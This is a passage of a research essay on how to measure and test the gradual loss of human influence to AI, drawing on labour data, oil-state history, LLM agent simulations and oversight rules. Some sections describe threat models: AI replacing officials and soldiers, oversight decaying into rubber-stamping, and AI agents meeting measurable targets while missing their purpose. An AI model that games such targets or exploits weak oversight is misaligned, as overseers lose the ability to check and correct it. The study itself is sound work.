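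Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed occupation groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the June 2026 gap comes from growth in the other groups, and firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of those they had.

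Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to support their own work. Base pay did not adjust in the same way, so anyone tracking only salaries would have missed the change.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but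 the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They present the results as descriptive patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

Studies elsewhere support parts of this picture. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain. In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. The study estimated that there were 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

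But Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, and that firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Hiring can fall without any loss of jobs if fewer people leave. A firm of 1,000 that loses 100 people a year must hire 100 to stay the same size. If only 80 leave, it needs to hire only 80, a 20% drop in hiring. This still hurts young people, who rely most on new openings, but AI may have little to do with it.

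Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026 in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that factors other than AI contributed. A fall in youth hiring alone is therefore poor evidence about AI. The Canadian finding is consistent with the American result, since hiring can be weak in both exposed and less exposed jobs and still differ between them. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms' adoption of AI is still modest.

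Even proof that AI affects jobs would not show that it affects people's influence. A graduate who becomes an electrician because law firms have stopped hiring still earns a wage and votes, and may have more bargaining power than a junior lawyer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives one reason to think the loss of junior jobs matters anyway. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a profession that automates its junior tasks may later have too few people who can check what its AI systems produce. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". This is a theoretical prediction, and headcounts cannot confirm it until the people not being hired as juniors today would have become senior.

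Headcounts can also miss changes in what workers do. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report in which a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at more than 20 companies. In the uses of AI the group examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. A supervisor who can stop the system has more influence than one who only watches it, but employment statistics count each as one job.

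### Governments

The simplest indicator for governments is how often officials use AI to draft laws or decide cases. No statistical agency appears to publish a regular count. UNESCO surveyed 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other people working in justice systems in 96 countries and reported in 2024 that 44% had used AI tools for work. People chose whether to respond, so this is not a reliable estimate for courts in general. It also doesn't distinguish a judge who asked for a summary of a long filing from one who asked for a verdict.

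Counts of AI-drafted laws depend on people disclosing that they used AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about water meters before most members learned that ChatGPT had written it. No official record would have shown ChatGPT's role if the councilor who used it had kept quiet. The case shows little loss of human influence over the result, though, because the councilor chose the subject and asked for the text.

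A second candidate is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that officials reject. In 2014, Polish job centers began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software was much simpler than current AI, and the program has since ended.

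A low rate can reflect either accurate software or inattentive officials. If officials override only real mistakes, then

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught

Two government offices can have the same override rate but let very different numbers of wrong decisions take effect. If one office's software is wrong in 1% of cases and officials catch 80% of its errors, the override rate is 0.8%. The rate is also 0.8% if the other office's software is wrong in 10% of cases and officials catch only 8% of its errors. Two wrong decisions in every 1,000 take effect in the first office, and 92 in the second. To estimate how often the software is wrong, governments would need to have independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases again without seeing its recommendations.

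People may pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks them to approve its actions, according to an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, as summarized by EconoTimes. A ministry that required more approvals from its officials could therefore end up with less oversight, even though its records would show more human decisions.

A third candidate, how well policy follows public opinion, comes closest to measuring influence. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the US government then did. After accounting for the preferences of affluent people and organized interest groups, it found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on policy.

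Other researchers dispute how much this shows. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the data and found that people with middle and high incomes agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, so any estimate of whose opinion mattered depends on the few on which they disagreed. The original study also measures how well policy matches opinion, and the two can match because the government persuaded the public or because both reacted to the same events.

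The result also limits the indicator's use in research on AI, because if ordinary Americans had almost no independent influence by this measure in 1981–2002, it has little room to fall. But Gilens and Page separated people by income, which would help distinguish gradual disempowerment from a concentration of power. Power has become more concentrated if governments stop responding to average citizens but still respond to the richest. If they stop responding to the richest as well, that would be much stronger evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Researchers would need to extend the data to the 2020s soon, because without a recent baseline they could not tell when any change began.

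### Culture

Researchers can estimate how much new text AI helps to write by looking for changes in word frequencies since ChatGPT's release. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped to write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, about 18% in complaints by customers of American financial companies, and about 14% in United Nations press releases. These shares may have changed considerably since. The method works on large collections of text but can't reliably classify a single document. It will also become less accurate as people adopt the words that are common in AI's writing.

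The complaints show why such a share is a poor measure of influence. A customer who struggles to write formal English may use AI to explain a grievance that a bank would otherwise have ignored. The share of text written by AI then rises even though the customer has gained influence.

The share of text that AI writes can also differ from its share of what people read. If AI writes 900 of 1,000 articles and each attracts 10 readers, while the 100 articles by people attract 1,000 readers each, AI accounts for 90% of the articles but only about 8% of the readings (9,000 of 109,000). An indicator based on reading time would be more informative, but the companies that run the largest platforms hold most of the data.

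Measuring AI's effect on how people speak comes closer to measuring its influence. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in recorded academic talks and podcasts after ChatGPT was released. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote, though this is less likely in conversation. A larger weakness of this indicator is that people can pick up a word without adopting any belief with it.

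Experiments show that biased writing assistants can shift the opinions people express, but nobody appears to publish a national figure for AI's effect on what people believe. A statistical agency could produce one by recruiting several thousand regular users each year, paying a random half to avoid AI assistants for two months, and asking everyone the same questions about politics and values before and after. The difference between the halves would estimate the direct effect of using AI, and the yearly results would show whether that effect was growing. The study would miss indirect effects, since people who avoid assistants still read articles written with AI and talk to friends who use it.

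Such a study would measure AI's influence on people, but disempowerment also depends on people's influence over culture. To measure that, the agency could ask people which kinds of entertainment and news they would, on reflection, like more or less of, then record how their consumption changed over the following year. If most people wanted to spend less time on short videos but spent more each year, they would not be getting the culture they wanted. People often failed to act on such preferences long before AI, so only a widening gap between what they wanted and what they consumed would suggest a change in their influence.

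### A dashboard and an unpublished index

The website *Tracking AI Influence* attempts to monitor gradual disempowerment directly. It aims to gather "important metrics that indicate the influence of AIs" and is organized around three key indicators and a feed of recent news. Its introduction does not explain what change in an indicator would be cause for concern. AI influence can also grow without human influence shrinking. When an AI assistant helps tenants win a case against their landlord, both the assistant and the tenants have influenced the result.

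In the August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud described a more ambitious project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud said others were doing most of the work, including Kulveit and Deger Turan, who is another co-author of the original paper and chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus. Wiblin's summary calls it an initiative to track "how much agency humans are actually losing over time". Duvenaud described the aim slightly differently, as writing questions precise enough for experts and skilled forecasters to say whether they expect people to lose control.

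Nobody appears to have published the index by December 2026. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, none about gradual disempowerment. The closest was an AI Diffusion Index of 21 questions on how quickly society will integrate AI through 2030, which is again mostly about AI use.

Metaculus, however, already has a method for turning a vague question, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, into a score between −100 and 100. It collects forecasts on a set of more specific questions and combines them (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). It used a similar approach for its *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, for which political scientists chose 39 indicators in six areas, including electoral integrity and the rule of law. One indicator is whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. When Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*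 discussed it, 86 people had made forecasts and the combined probability was 3.5%. The index rises as such probabilities rise.

Anyone can inspect the questions in a forecasting index, and a few biased experts can't easily control the result. But this approach suits democracy better than human influence. People can agree on whether and when an opponent was kept off the ballot. The political scientists had also been monitoring democratic norms since 2017, so they had earlier work to build on. Human influence could decline for twenty years without any comparable event, and an index would then tend to include whatever was easiest to settle, such as AI's share of some activity.

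Researchers have little other work to build on. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an online list of research needs, says that society needs comprehensive ways to detect disempowerment. It offers two resources, the original paper by Kulveit and colleagues and the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies what people use Claude for. A forum post, *I started with a workplace question*, also treats indicators of how much influence people retain as still to be developed.

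Duvenaud is also working on forecasting changes that are hard to quantify. With Alec Radford, who helped to create OpenAI's GPT models, and a few others, he is training language models only on text written before a certain year. They could test how much probability a model trained on text up to 1930 assigns to real newspaper headlines from 1940, adjust their method until it does well, then apply it to a current model and possible headlines from 2035. They would not have to decide now whether a measure such as the employment rate will still matter then.

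One problem with this approach is that later text slips into the training data with the wrong date, and removing it has taken much of the effort. Another is that asking about a specific event hints that it may happen. Duvenaud jokes that if a visitor from the future asked someone about Lithuania invading Canada, that person would start to worry about it. Scoring whole headlines reduces this second problem, but the scores then depend heavily on style, so a model could do badly only because it failed to guess a new nickname for the president.

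### Combining indicators and preventing manipulation

Even with good indicators, a single index can rise or fall depending on how its designers combine them. A hypothetical index might have three parts, each set at 100 in the first year: the share of revenue that depends on people's work, how closely policy follows public opinion, and the share of reading time spent on work by people. Ten years later the parts are at 95, 70 and 110. The index falls to about 92 if they are weighted equally, but rises to 104.5 if reading time gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each.

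| Method | Calculation | Index after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (95 + 70 + 110) / 3 | 91.7 |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 | 19 + 7 + 77 | 103 |
| Lowest indicator only | 70 | 70 |

People appear to have lost influence under equal weights but gained it under the second set, although the data are identical. If the first weight stays at 0.2, the index shows a decline whenever policy's weight is above 0.175. A government that wanted to report a gain could give policy a weight of 0.15 and culture a weight of 0.65, which might seem reasonable to most readers.

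No statistical technique can settle how to weight the indicators, because the choice depends on disputed claims. Averaging them lets a gain in culture offset a loss in politics, which makes sense if people can use their strength in one system to defend their position in another, as Tom Davidson expects. If losses spread from one system to the others, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the lowest indicator is a better warning. By using either method, researchers would assume part of what they want to find out. They could avoid this by publishing the indicators separately. If they also want a single figure, they could choose the weights before seeing the data and report how much the result changes under other weights.

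Leaving out an indicator has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, which bears on Douglas's question about things that matter but are hard to measure. If nobody can yet measure how closely policy follows opinion, the index averages the other two indicators to get 102.5 and omits the largest loss. Marking the missing indicator "not measured" would be more honest than reporting a score that leaves it out.

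Once governments or companies have to meet targets, they have a reason to manipulate the figures. A ministry told to keep its override rate above 5% could have officials reject AI recommendations on trivial matters, then reinstate them later. Catalini and colleagues expect a more general version of this problem, with AI agents meeting measurable targets but not the unmeasured intentions behind them. Measured activity would keep rising while its value to people fell. They call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", and most standard economic indicators would probably look excellent there.

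Checks that institutions can't prepare for, such as planting errors in a random sample of decisions without notice, are harder to manipulate than routine statistics. An agency that reports to the government would be poorly placed to carry them out because, as Douglas notes, governments may have an incentive to reduce human influence in the long term.

People may also fight over the definitions. Duvenaud's example is an indicator of whether people receive more than 10% of national income. Hybrids of people and AI might demand to count as human, and if they succeeded, the human share could rise sharply while people as we know them received almost nothing. Duvenaud allows that such beings might deserve to count, in which case the higher figure would be correct. Statisticians could at least publish the share under both definitions.

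## Testing the mechanisms with historical cases and simulated societies

Researchers can study gradual disempowerment in places where part of the process has already happened, or build a small simulated society and change one condition at a time. They can't run a direct experiment, because that would take two similar civilizations, only one of them with AI, and decades of waiting.

Historical cases involve real governments and people, but nobody assigned the conditions at random, so something other than the proposed mechanism may explain the outcome. Even a well-established effect from the past may not carry over to AI. Simulations make causes easier to identify because a researcher can run the same society many times with and without a single change. But applying the results to people requires separate evidence that the simulated agents behave like them.

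### Oil states

History offers the most evidence on the claim that states neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. In their account, citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government uses its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) apply this parallel to AI in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They expect governments that live on taxes from AI to lose their incentive to look after citizens.

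Political scientists tested the oil claim long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Ross tested three explanations: governments use low taxes and patronage to quiet demands for democracy, they spend the money on security forces, or the country grows rich without the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Ross found at least limited support for all three, so oil may hinder democracy partly for reasons unrelated to taxation.

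Hundreds of studies followed, and Ross (2015) reviewed them in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* Another review by Ross, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that oil wealth makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. Suppose hereditary rulers had governed a country for a century before anyone found oil there. The country would appear in the data as an oil-rich autocracy even if oil had not changed how it was governed. Causation can also run the other way, since a bad government may drive away every industry except oil and leave its country dependent on it.

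Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to remove these errors by following each country over time. They used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on resources. A permanent feature of a country, such as its geography, can't explain a change within it. One of their measures of reliance was the percentage of government revenue that came from resources, which is very close to the quantity in the claim about AI. They found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarianism, and many of their tests suggested a "resource blessing". They also examined 53 resource-reliant states one by one and judged that only eight might have suffered politically.

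Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and models and reached a different conclusion for recent decades. Countries produced almost no oil for most of the 200 years. No country produced $100 worth per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. The producing countries' governments took control of that money in the 1970s, mainly by nationalizing the companies' assets.

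If the effect depends on a government's own income, it should appear only after that change, and it does. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without it democratized at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate when Andersen and Ross limited the oil group to countries producing at least $500 per person. The result also held in their full statistical model, whichever year between 1982 and 1990 they chose as the turning point.

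Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the 53 states, most of which had become more democratic. Suppose ten oil states each gain 2 points on a democracy scale while similar states without oil gain 6. The comparison suggests that oil reduced each oil state's gain by 4 points, but someone who looked only at the oil states would see progress and conclude that oil did no harm.

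This is fairly good evidence that oil money in a government's hands helped autocracies survive after 1980, but weaker evidence of why. Andersen and Ross looked for a break after earlier studies had found a curse in recent data, and other things changed around 1980, including the wave of democratization in Latin America and then Eastern Europe. Their model allows for events that affect every country in a given year, but an event that mainly affected countries without oil could still produce part of the gap. Oil's effect also seems to vary by region. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were *more* likely to become democratic than those without it.

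A government can deny people democracy without neglecting them. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ross, by contrast, set out to explain why the *high-income* Arab states had not become democratic. *Oil Nontax Revenue and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* notes that such governments stay in power by methods ranging from buying political support to repression. A Saudi citizen with a public-sector salary and no vote in a national election is much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. The oil studies therefore support the claim that governments can withhold political influence from people they don't tax, but give much less support to the claim that such governments let people go hungry.

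### Norway and the limits of the comparison

Norway has a large oil income and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, so oil revenue is not enough to make a government unresponsive. It could still make governments less responsive on average. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources: Curse or Blessing?*, treats the success of countries such as Norway and Botswana as the main puzzle for research on resource wealth.

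Norway may have stayed democratic after finding oil because its institutions came first, or because the state still needed taxpayers. Norwegians had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before the big oil discovery of 1969, so they could vote on what to do with the money. The government now saves its oil revenue in a fund, spends only about the fund's expected annual return (around 3% of its value), and still taxes its citizens heavily. Douglas, who listed Norway as a case worth studying, calls it a "non-rentier state", which suggests the second explanation.

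Botswana helps separate the two explanations. It held elections from independence in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first major diamond deposit, and its government came to depend heavily on diamond revenue. Elections continued anyway, which favors the explanation that institutions came first. But one party won every election until 2024, so Botswana is weaker evidence of responsive government than Norway.

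Oil states differ from the AI case in several ways, and not all of the differences make AI look worse. Andersen and Ross studied dictatorships that failed to become democratic, whereas the fear about AI is mostly that democracies will stop responding to their citizens. Norway was an established democracy when it received its oil fortune, and that did not happen there. To test the closer parallel, researchers would have to measure how well policy followed public opinion before and after the money arrived in countries that were already democratic.

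It also matters who receives the income. An oil field can't move abroad, but Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries. Governments may therefore be in the position of oil-producing states before the 1970s, when foreign firms took most of the gains. Andersen and Ross found no strong political curse in that period. People could still lose their jobs and economic influence, but their government would not become independent of them, because it would have no new source of revenue.

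However, every oil state still needs officials to run its ministries and soldiers who will obey orders, and it has reason to fear a revolt. This may explain why governments that do not tax their citizens still spend so much on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers, and to help governments stop protests before they grow. No oil state has been in that position, so the oil studies can't show how a government would behave in it.

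### Groups that outlived their usefulness

Douglas also proposed studying how power moved among several parts of society during the decline of the British aristocracy, Company rule in India, and the Meiji Restoration in Japan, but the list contains no findings. Historians have written about all three at length, mostly to answer other questions.

The British aristocracy is the most discussed historical case in this debate, though only as an analogy. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud said that aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new industrialists, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. He believed they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Matthew Barnett had used the same example to argue that many aristocrats lost power without becoming worse off. Estate accounts and probate records could settle this disagreement.

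The records could also show whether political power followed economic importance. Industry reached some English counties decades before others. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, landed families should have lost their seats in Parliament earlier in those counties, even if their own wealth had not fallen. If they lost seats everywhere at about the same time, national reforms would be a better explanation. Landed families lost power peacefully partly because of threats. In 1911 the House of Lords voted to give up its veto over most laws after the government threatened to create hundreds of new lords who would vote for the change.

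Company rule in India is awkward for the theory. The East India Company, a firm that answered to shareholders in London, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. During the famine that began a few years later, in which millions may have died, it went on collecting the land tax. The Company depended on Indian taxpayers for revenue and on Indian soldiers for its army, yet it treated them terribly. Dependence on people's taxes evidently does not guarantee that a ruler will look after them. The soldiers did have leverage, and their rebellion in 1857 led to the end of Company rule, but this was about ninety years after the famine. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that rebellion is the kind of last resort they fear people will lose.

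The Meiji Restoration of 1868 may be the closest historical parallel to a whole group losing its job. The samurai were hereditary warriors who lived on stipends from their lords. Japan's new government introduced conscription in 1873 and no longer needed a warrior class. In 1876 it replaced the remaining stipends with government bonds, which soon lost much of their value to inflation. Some samurai revolted the next year and lost to a largely conscript army.

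People who live on payments from a state that does not need them could be in a similar position to the samurai who lost their stipends. But some former samurai led the government that abolished the stipends, and others became officials, teachers and businessmen. They could retrain because the new economy still needed skilled people.

All of these cases share a selection bias, because people chose them by thinking of groups that lost power and then noticing a resemblance to AI. To estimate how often groups lose influence after losing their usefulness, a researcher would have to list groups whose work lost its value before finding out what happened to them. In each case, the influence also passed to other people, so none of the cases can show how control might pass away from people altogether.

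### Competition between states

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, has come closer to studying history with this question in mind. MacInnes and Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, argue that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly, according to the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do). The workshop talk was called "The history of technologically provoked welfare erosion". Dafoe was working on related ideas by 2019, when he wrote unpublished notes titled "Value Erosion", which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites in its discussion of competitive pressure.

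If a new technology lets a state become stronger by spending less on its people, a state that keeps spending may lose territory or independence to one that cuts back, so the argument does not require cruel rulers. At the same workshop, Liam Patell of GovAI, a research institute, responded with a model from evolutionary game theory, arguing that with only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

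A made-up calculation, separate from Patell's model, suggests why the number of states could matter. Suppose a state can gain 15 units this year by cutting welfare to build weapons. The others then follow, and every state loses the 5 units a year it had gained from restraint. Each state values a benefit 10% less for every year it has to wait. There is also a 5% chance each year that any given rival will cut welfare anyway, for its own reasons. With one rival, restraint is worth about 29.5 units in future years, which is more than the 15 a state would gain by cutting welfare now. With 19 rivals, the chance that none of them cuts welfare in a given year is only 38%, and the value of restraint falls to about 2.6 units, so every state has a reason to cut welfare first.

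Other research suggests that competition can help citizens. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* models rulers who invest in public goods because workers and capital would otherwise leave for a neighboring country. In the model, this investment gives citizens less reason to fight for democracy and rulers less reason to resist it. Using data from after the Second World War, the study found that countries changed their level of democracy less often when their neighbors were financially open. This supports the model's prediction about stability, but the test did not measure whether citizens were better off.

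*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, apparently because their leaders feared falling behind. This supports the prediction that rivalry will push states to adopt AI, but it doesn't show how adoption will affect their citizens.

These results are compatible if competition rewards whatever makes a state strong. For two centuries, that has often been a healthy and willing population. Duvenaud thinks democracy spread because states that educated and empowered their citizens had better armies and economies. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes a similar point about war, and warns that robot soldiers may follow orders that human ones would refuse.

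If competition between states has sometimes been good for ordinary people because states needed them, military rivalry should improve their treatment when armies need millions of them, and improve it less, or worsen it, when small professional forces do the fighting. Researchers could test this by comparing how schooling, voting rights and welfare spending responded to foreign threats in countries with and without mass conscription. If threats had the same effect in both, the need for citizens would not explain the benefit.

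### Simulated societies

Language models have made it easy to build artificial populations whose members talk to one another. Douglas wants to use these populations to study how ideas spread among AI systems, and how well groups of them escape bad situations that no member can leave on its own. Duvenaud likes the new simulations of villages and small economies but calls them "very ridiculously oversimplified".

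In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran an experiment on culture in which 24 to 200 agents played a naming game. In each round, the agents met in pairs and each picked a name from the same short list. They earned points if their names matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could remember only its own recent encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

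The groups soon settled on one shared name. They also favored some names over others, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. A safety test on any one agent would have missed this bias, because it arose only through interaction. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name. Enough of these agents could overturn the convention, but the share needed ranged from about 2% of the population to about two-thirds, depending on the model and the name.

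Cooperation varied just as much in an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents took turns deciding how much of their wealth to give away, and each recipient received double what the donor gave up. All the agents gained if they all gave, but each did better by keeping its own money. After each generation, the richest half survived and were joined by new agents that had seen their strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and became much richer, while groups of GPT-4o did not. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited.

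Tom Davidson disagrees with "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) about whether more capable AI would make cooperation easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar abilities, so ability alone is unlikely to explain the gap in cooperation between them. Developers' training choices may therefore matter more than either side assumed. However, the results varied between runs of the same model, and both models are now old.

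Such experiments give direct evidence about populations of AI agents but much weaker evidence about human societies. The evidence about AI agents will matter if AI systems increasingly deal with one another. As evidence about people, the experiments are limited because the agents were trained on a great deal of text about human behavior, including descriptions of naming games and cooperation experiments. An agent that cooperates may be responding to an incentive, or it may be repeating what participants did in a study from its training data. Agents also have no children to feed and no home to lose, so they don't face the pressures that make people strike, emigrate or revolt.

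Copies of one model are also too similar. If 60 of 100 residents favor a new road, a simulated town of 100 copies might favor it by 98 to 2, because every copy is slightly biased toward the same argument. This would understate minority opinion and could make culture look far easier to shift than it is. Using several models helps less than one might expect. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, point out that nearly all modern models are related, because their developers trained them on the web or on the output of other models trained on it.

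Simulations are more convincing when combined with records of real behavior. At the workshop where MacInnes spoke, Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented an empirical study of "culture lock-in", in which AI output influences what people write and so entrenches a belief or practice. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues simulated this loop and also examined real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in the conversations fell abruptly after OpenAI released new versions and stayed lower, though a change in who was using ChatGPT, or what for, might have had the same effect.

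### Forecasting with models trained only on old text

We can't test whether a model would have predicted the fall of the Soviet Union if its training text describes that event. Duvenaud's plan to test forecasting methods on models trained only on old text would avoid this problem, and an early version of the test has taken place.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising each one was to the model, meaning how low a probability the model assigned to the text. A probability of one in two counts as one bit of surprise, and one in four counts as two. They then divided each description's total by its length.

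talkie assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930 than to descriptions of earlier ones. The drop was clearest for the 1950s and 1960s, and then the probabilities leveled off. A model that could forecast only the near future would produce this pattern, but so would a model that could not forecast at all. A description of an event from 1965 contains names and inventions that no writer used in 1930, and these would lower its probability even if the event itself were easy to foresee. To isolate foresight, researchers could write one true and several false versions of an event in the vocabulary of 1930 and check whether the model gives the true version the highest probability.

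The training data also accidentally included later text. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Training on later text would make talkie's forecasts look better than they are.

Levine and colleagues have also had trouble with text quality. A model learns about 30% as efficiently from old books transcribed by standard software as from the same books transcribed by people, although simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. In April they were training a larger model and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They plan further tests of how forecasting improves with model size and worsens with distance into the future.

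A more useful test for gradual disempowerment would use conditional forecasts. Prospectors did not find oil in Saudi Arabia until 1938, in Libya until the late 1950s, or in Norway's waters until the 1960s. Researchers could describe each country as it was in 1930 to a model whose training data ends that year, and ask how the country's government would treat its citizens fifty years later if it had a great deal of oil and if it didn't. They could then compare the forecasts with what happened in countries that found oil and in similar ones that didn't.

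If the model correctly predicted which governments would stay responsive, researchers would have some reason to ask a current model the same question about AI revenue. They would still have only a few dozen countries to check the predictions against, and all of those countries' governments needed human officials and soldiers.

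## Interventions and whether their effects can be measured

Historical cases and simulations can suggest how people lose influence, but preventing the loss takes interventions and tests of whether they work. Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible remedies into four groups: measuring the loss, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and learning how to keep a whole civilization serving its people. The fourth is barely a proposal yet, and Douglas guesses that people will have to wait for well-aligned AI systems to help solve the problem.

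Proposed limits on AI include laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue. To strengthen people's influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.

They acknowledge that limits are weak, calling them "stopgaps". A limit usually means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more people gain by evading the limit. Suppose a law requiring human loan officers costs a bank $2 million a year, while moving its lending abroad would cost $10 million a year, so the bank obeys. If better AI raises the cost of obeying to $30 million, the bank moves its lending abroad, even though the law hasn't changed.

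### Keeping people in decisions

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum numbers of people for groups that decide high-stakes questions in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Each field would set its own minimum. This intervention acts on the link between automation and the loss of control over the state. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treat the makeup of these groups as a measurable part of AI risk.

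The first organization to adopt such a minimum has to pay for staff and accept slower decisions. The burden on a benefits office is mostly financial, but a navy could lose a ship because of a thirty-second delay if its enemy lets software fire without approval. A military minimum therefore probably needs an agreement between rivals.

RAND's planned agency audits would estimate how human decision-making changes when an institution starts using a new AI model. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that governments, companies and researchers could use them. An audit would have to examine the institution as well as the model, because the same model might summarize files in one ministry and rank applicants in another. RAND does not appear to have published an audit as of December 2026. The most convincing audit would give the model to randomly chosen offices first and compare them with the offices still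 waiting for it.

Some laws already require a minimum role for humans. European data protection rules give people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These rules can keep a person in a role even if that person no longer has influence over the decisions.

The simplest reason human approval can become rubber-stamping is lack of time. An official who must approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one official can do 48 a day, so the office needs nine officials to review them all. With only one, the office can comply with the approval rule on paper while the software decides nearly everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes review turning into rubber-stamping as the usual result of high volume.

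Even reviewers with enough time may follow a recommendation too closely. The same work describes an experiment in which people anchored on an algorithm's score, so seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

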